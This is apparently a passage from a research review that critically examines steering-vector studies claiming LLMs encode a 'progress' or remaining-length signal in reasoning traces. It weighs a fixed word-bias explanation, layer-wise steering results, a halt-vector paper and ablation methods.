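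At 2,048 tokens most of the advantage is gone, and Llama-8B gets fewer answers right with steering (102) than without it (112). Formatting may explain part of that drop, because Llama-8B often leaves out the box around its answer and wrote nine fewer boxed answers with steering.

With the concise prompt, steering at 2,048 tokens raises the number of wrong answers from 5 to 37 for Qwen-32B and from 19 to 50 for Llama-8B. These results conflict with Eisenstadt and colleagues' conclusion that their method shortens reasoning without adding errors, though that conclusion is roughly true of Qwen-32B at 512 tokens with the standard prompt. When the prompt already asks for brevity, steering seems to end some traces before the model has found the right answer.

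They also report that steering shortened Llama-8B's answers on GSM8K with the concise prompt by about 30%, from an average of roughly 500 tokens to fewer than 350. But the model also finished fewer answers within 1,024 tokens, 211 of 300 with steering compared with 273 without it. If the averages come from the same runs, counting each of the 89 unfinished answers as 1,024 tokens would put the steered average above 450, so the reported figure probably excludes them. Part of the reduction could then come from leaving out the longest answers.

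Steering did make many of these answers shorter, and the number finished within 256 tokens rose from 13 to 70. The vector seems to shorten some answers a lot while keeping others from finishing, perhaps by making the model repeat itself. This is odd if the vector simply increases the model's estimate of how far along it is.

Another group tested the fixed vector on the same two models, with mixed results (*Adaptive Overclocking*, 2025). With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen-32B's correct answers on MATH-500 rose from 75 to 95 at α = 100. With the same limit on GSM8K, Llama-8B's correct answers rose from 174 without steering to 192 at α = 50, but fell to 86 at α = 100.

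These numbers support the finding that the vector affects both models and suggest that strong steering harms Llama-8B, but they are too rough to support much more. The unsteered scores are very different from the original ones (174 against 40 for Llama-8B on GSM8K), and one entry has 215 correct answers out of 212 answered. The experiments also have no random-direction control.

### A fixed bias towards some words

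Eisenstadt and colleagues infer from the shorter traces that θ is an "active control signal" and not just a correlate of progress. They don't discuss a simpler explanation that follows from where they add the vector.

They add it after all the attention layers, when the model only has to turn the hidden state into a score for each word. The score of word v is u_v·h, where u_v is the word's own vector of output weights. If θ enters after the final normalisation (the last rescaling of the hidden state), the new score is

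u_v·(h + αθ) = u_v·h + α(u_v·θ).

The added term depends on the word but not on h, so it is the same at token 5 and at token 1,500. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so steering multiplies each word's probability by a fixed factor, e^(α u_v·θ), before the rescaling. Adding one constant per word to the scores would produce exactly the same text without changing any hidden state.

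The paper doesn't specify whether θ enters before or after the final normalisation, but the argument survives either way. In these two models, normalisation divides the hidden state by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a fixed weight. If θ enters first, the new score is

k(u_v·h̃) + αb_v/s′,

where h̃ is the normalised state without steering, s′ is the size of the altered state, and b_v is a constant for each word. The factor k is the same for all words, so it only makes the model's choices somewhat more or less random. The strength of the bias now varies from step to step, but the words it favours stay the same. *Adaptive Overclocking* also proposes a method that varies α with the model's uncertainty about the next token, and the same applies there.

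A fixed bias can still look well timed, because it makes the model finish sooner mostly in places where it already has an answer. Suppose the bias makes the end-thinking marker ten times as likely relative to every other word. In the middle of a calculation, where the marker has a probability of 0.0001, this changes almost nothing. After the model has stated a result, the marker might have a probability of 0.2, which the bias raises to 0.71. A bias against "Wait" would work the same way. If the model writes "Wait" half the time after stating a result, making the word ten times less likely relative to every other word reduces that to 9%.

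θ is likely to favour words of this kind. The last layer's hidden states mainly determine the next word, and Eisenstadt and colleagues fitted θ to distinguish late states from early ones. The easiest way to tell them apart depends partly on whether they lead to late words, such as the closing answer box, or to opening words. Adding θ would then make late words more likely, even in a model with no estimate of its progress.

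The printed examples fit this explanation. Three of the four steered traces drop the usual "Okay, so I" and start directly on the problem, and two of those begin with "To". Liu and colleagues found that in related models, changing only the first word can halve the length of the rest of a GSM8K trace. A bias against "Okay" at the first token could therefore account for much of the shortening.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found this kind of effect with a different last-layer vector, which they trained by reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at mathematics. The vector mostly raised the probability that the response would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about three quarters of the improvement in accuracy.

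The progress vector needs the same test. Multiplying θ by the output weights would show which words it makes more likely. Researchers could then apply this bias only at the first token, only to the end-thinking marker, or to everything except words like "Wait" and "Hmm", and measure how much of the shortening remains.

The hidden state's natural component along θ also affects the word scores, so the output layer does use the direction in that narrow sense. But by the last layer, the model may already have largely determined the next word. A high progress reading there could result from the choice to finish rather than cause it.

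At this layer, a better control than a random direction would be a hand-made bias against "Okay", "Wait" and "Hmm", adjusted to shorten traces by the same amount as the progress vector. If accuracy were just as good with this bias, θ would have no advantage that depends on progress. A random vector would raise some words and lower others with no pattern, so the progress vector would probably shorten traces more even if it were only a word bias. The same limit applies to *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026), where the altered states go only to the output layer.

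Eisenstadt and colleagues also show that the readout is higher in a steered trace than in the unsteered trace for the same problem. Any accurate readout would show this, because the steered trace is shorter. At token 600, the steered trace of 806 tokens is 74% complete, while the unsteered one, which runs past 2,048 tokens, is less than 30% complete.

### Steering at an earlier layer

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. They took the probe's weights for one layer, scaled them to unit norm, and added α times the result to that layer's hidden state at every position. The probe predicts the remaining length, so a positive α should lengthen answers and a negative α should shorten them.

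The table shows the typical length of a steered answer divided by the length of the unsteered answer to the same problem. The brackets show the share of answers that reached the 1,024-token limit, which is 0.5% without steering.

| α | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.17 (0%) | 0.41 (25.3%) | 0.39 (0%) |
| −8 | 0.09 (0%) | 0.23 (0.2%) | 0.65 (0%) |
| −4 | 0.60 (0.6%) | 0.71 (0%) | 0.94 (0.2%) |
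| +4 | 0.83 (0.8%) | 3.25 (67.1%) | 1.05 (0.7%) |
| +8 | 2.98 (82.5%) | 4.77 (99.9%) | 1.21 (2.1%) |
| +12 | 4.71 (100%) | 4.78 (100%) | 2.99 (58.0%) |

At layer 24, three quarters of the way up the model, the average answer lengthens steadily from 155 tokens at α = −8 to 227 without steering and 283 at α = +8. An extra 1.6% of answers run on until they reach the limit at α = +8, but this accounts for only about 13 of the 56 tokens added there.

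The results at layers 8 and 16 are irregular. Setting α = +4 shortens answers at layer 8, but at layer 16 it makes two thirds of them reach the limit. At both layers, α = −12 gives longer answers than α = −8.

The size of the push may be part of the reason. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so adding a vector of length 8 disturbs them more at layer 8 than at layer 24. Scaling each push to the average size of the hidden states at that layer would make the comparison fairer. Merzouk and colleagues also chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing all the results, so the smooth pattern needs confirmation on another dataset or model.

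A change at layer 24 can affect later computation, unlike a change after the last attention layer. Layers 25 to 32 process the altered hidden state, and their attention modules store values computed from it for use in processing later tokens. If the model has a mechanism in those last eight layers that compares an estimate of the remaining length with some threshold, steering at layer 24 could affect it.

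A word bias could still account for some of the effect, because hidden states are running sums and the vector added at layer 24 is still present at the output layer. Researchers could isolate the rest of the effect by subtracting the same vector just before the output layer, which would leave only the changes that layers 25 to 32 made in response to it.

Sinii and colleagues ran a similar test near the top of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they let a vector for the second-to-last layer bypass the last layer, accuracy fell, so the last layer's processing had contributed to the benefit. Vectors at earlier layers also shifted the final hidden state in a very different direction from the last-layer vector (cosine similarity about 0.21). The length effect at layer 24 may therefore be more than a word bias, but nobody has measured the word bias separately from the rest of the effect.

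How steered answers change could also help show whether the model uses the signal to stop. If the model stops when its estimate of remaining length reaches zero, adding 50 tokens to the estimate at every step would keep it above zero, and answers would run on after they were complete. Subtracting 50 would cut off the ending. Neither change would affect the opening. A length increase of about a fifth, with few answers reaching the length limit, looks more like wordier writing than a countdown that never reaches zero, though the contrast would be less sharp in practice because stopping is probabilistic. Comparing the steered and unsteered answers line by line would show where the extra tokens are.

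### What the layer 24 result leaves open

Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test random directions as a control, measure task accuracy under steering, or remove the natural signal. At layer 24, steering one way lengthens answers and steering the other way shortens them. The researchers consider this symmetry consistent with a specific effect, but any direction linked to wordiness would also produce it.

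The statistical tests don't show that the effect is specific to the probe's direction either, because a random vector of the same magnitude might also give significant results. All 18 combinations of layer and push differ significantly from no steering, including those where nearly every answer reaches the length limit.

The study's control probe would be a good comparison for steering, alongside random vectors. It was trained with labels shuffled within each answer, so it could learn only about total length. If steering with the control probe's weights changed length just as well, the effect would come from a general tendency towards long or short answers, not from an estimate of remaining length that falls as the answer proceeds.

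Steering could shorten an answer by making the model skip a necessary step, so task accuracy matters. Instead of accuracy, the study measures how probable each steered answer is under the unsteered model. The typical probability per token is 0.84 without steering and 0.73 at layer 24 with α = −8, so the text remains fairly normal. But this measure can miss failures such as loops, because repetitive text is easy to predict. At layer 16 with α = +12, every answer runs to the limit, yet the typical probability is still 0.76.

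### A direction that can trigger stopping

*The Halt Vector* (2026) adds a stopping direction to the hidden states, with the strength set as a percentage of their average size. At layer 6, a positive strength makes the model stop almost immediately, and a negative strength prevents it from finishing. Over 128 problems, the correlation between strength and length is −0.60. The paper also includes a control that the two studies above lack, which is to add a different direction at the same strength. The correlation is then +0.09, so the change in length isn't just the result of disturbing the hidden states.

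The effect depends on the layer here too. At layer 18, the correlation is −0.82, and a push of 10% shortens the output by 31% and leaves accuracy near 56%. Accuracy is best preserved at layer 24, but the correlation there is only −0.24.

This is good evidence that a direction in the hidden states can trigger stopping, but it doesn't show that the direction contains an estimate of the work left. The loss of accuracy is acceptable for this method because the vector is meant to be applied only once a forced answer would already be correct. Something other than the vector therefore has to determine when to stop.

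A model could have such a trigger without keeping a running estimate of remaining length. It might activate the direction when it has stated a final answer and found nothing to correct. A progress probe would read high at that moment because the end usually follows, but it would be detecting the trigger, not a countdown. A first check for overlap would be to measure the angle between the halt vector and a progress direction from the same model.

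### Removing the natural signal

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have erased a fitted progress or remaining-length direction and measured whether the model still stops in the right place. In the closest experiment, Rufail and colleagues removed attention heads linked to the Progress Helix and the texts grew longer, but damage to the model's calculations could explain that result.

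Erasing only the direction of the probe's weights, w, from the hidden states would not be enough. The weights partly serve to cancel noise, so they may not point in the direction in which hidden states move as the text proceeds. That direction is Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states (a table of how their entries vary together). Unless w and Σw are parallel, erasing w leaves information about progress in the rest of the hidden state.

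Researchers should therefore fit a new probe after each removal and continue until new probes no longer beat a position-only baseline. The random control would have to remove the same number of directions. Researchers would also have to remove the directions at every layer, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* did, because later layers can write the information back.

Researchers could best measure the effect by running the model over answers it has already written, with and without the signal, and comparing the stop token's probability at each position. If the model uses the signal, removing it should make stopping less likely at the real ending and perhaps more likely at places where the answer only seems complete, such as after an intermediate result. Because the text is identical in both runs, loops and changes of style couldn't affect the comparison.
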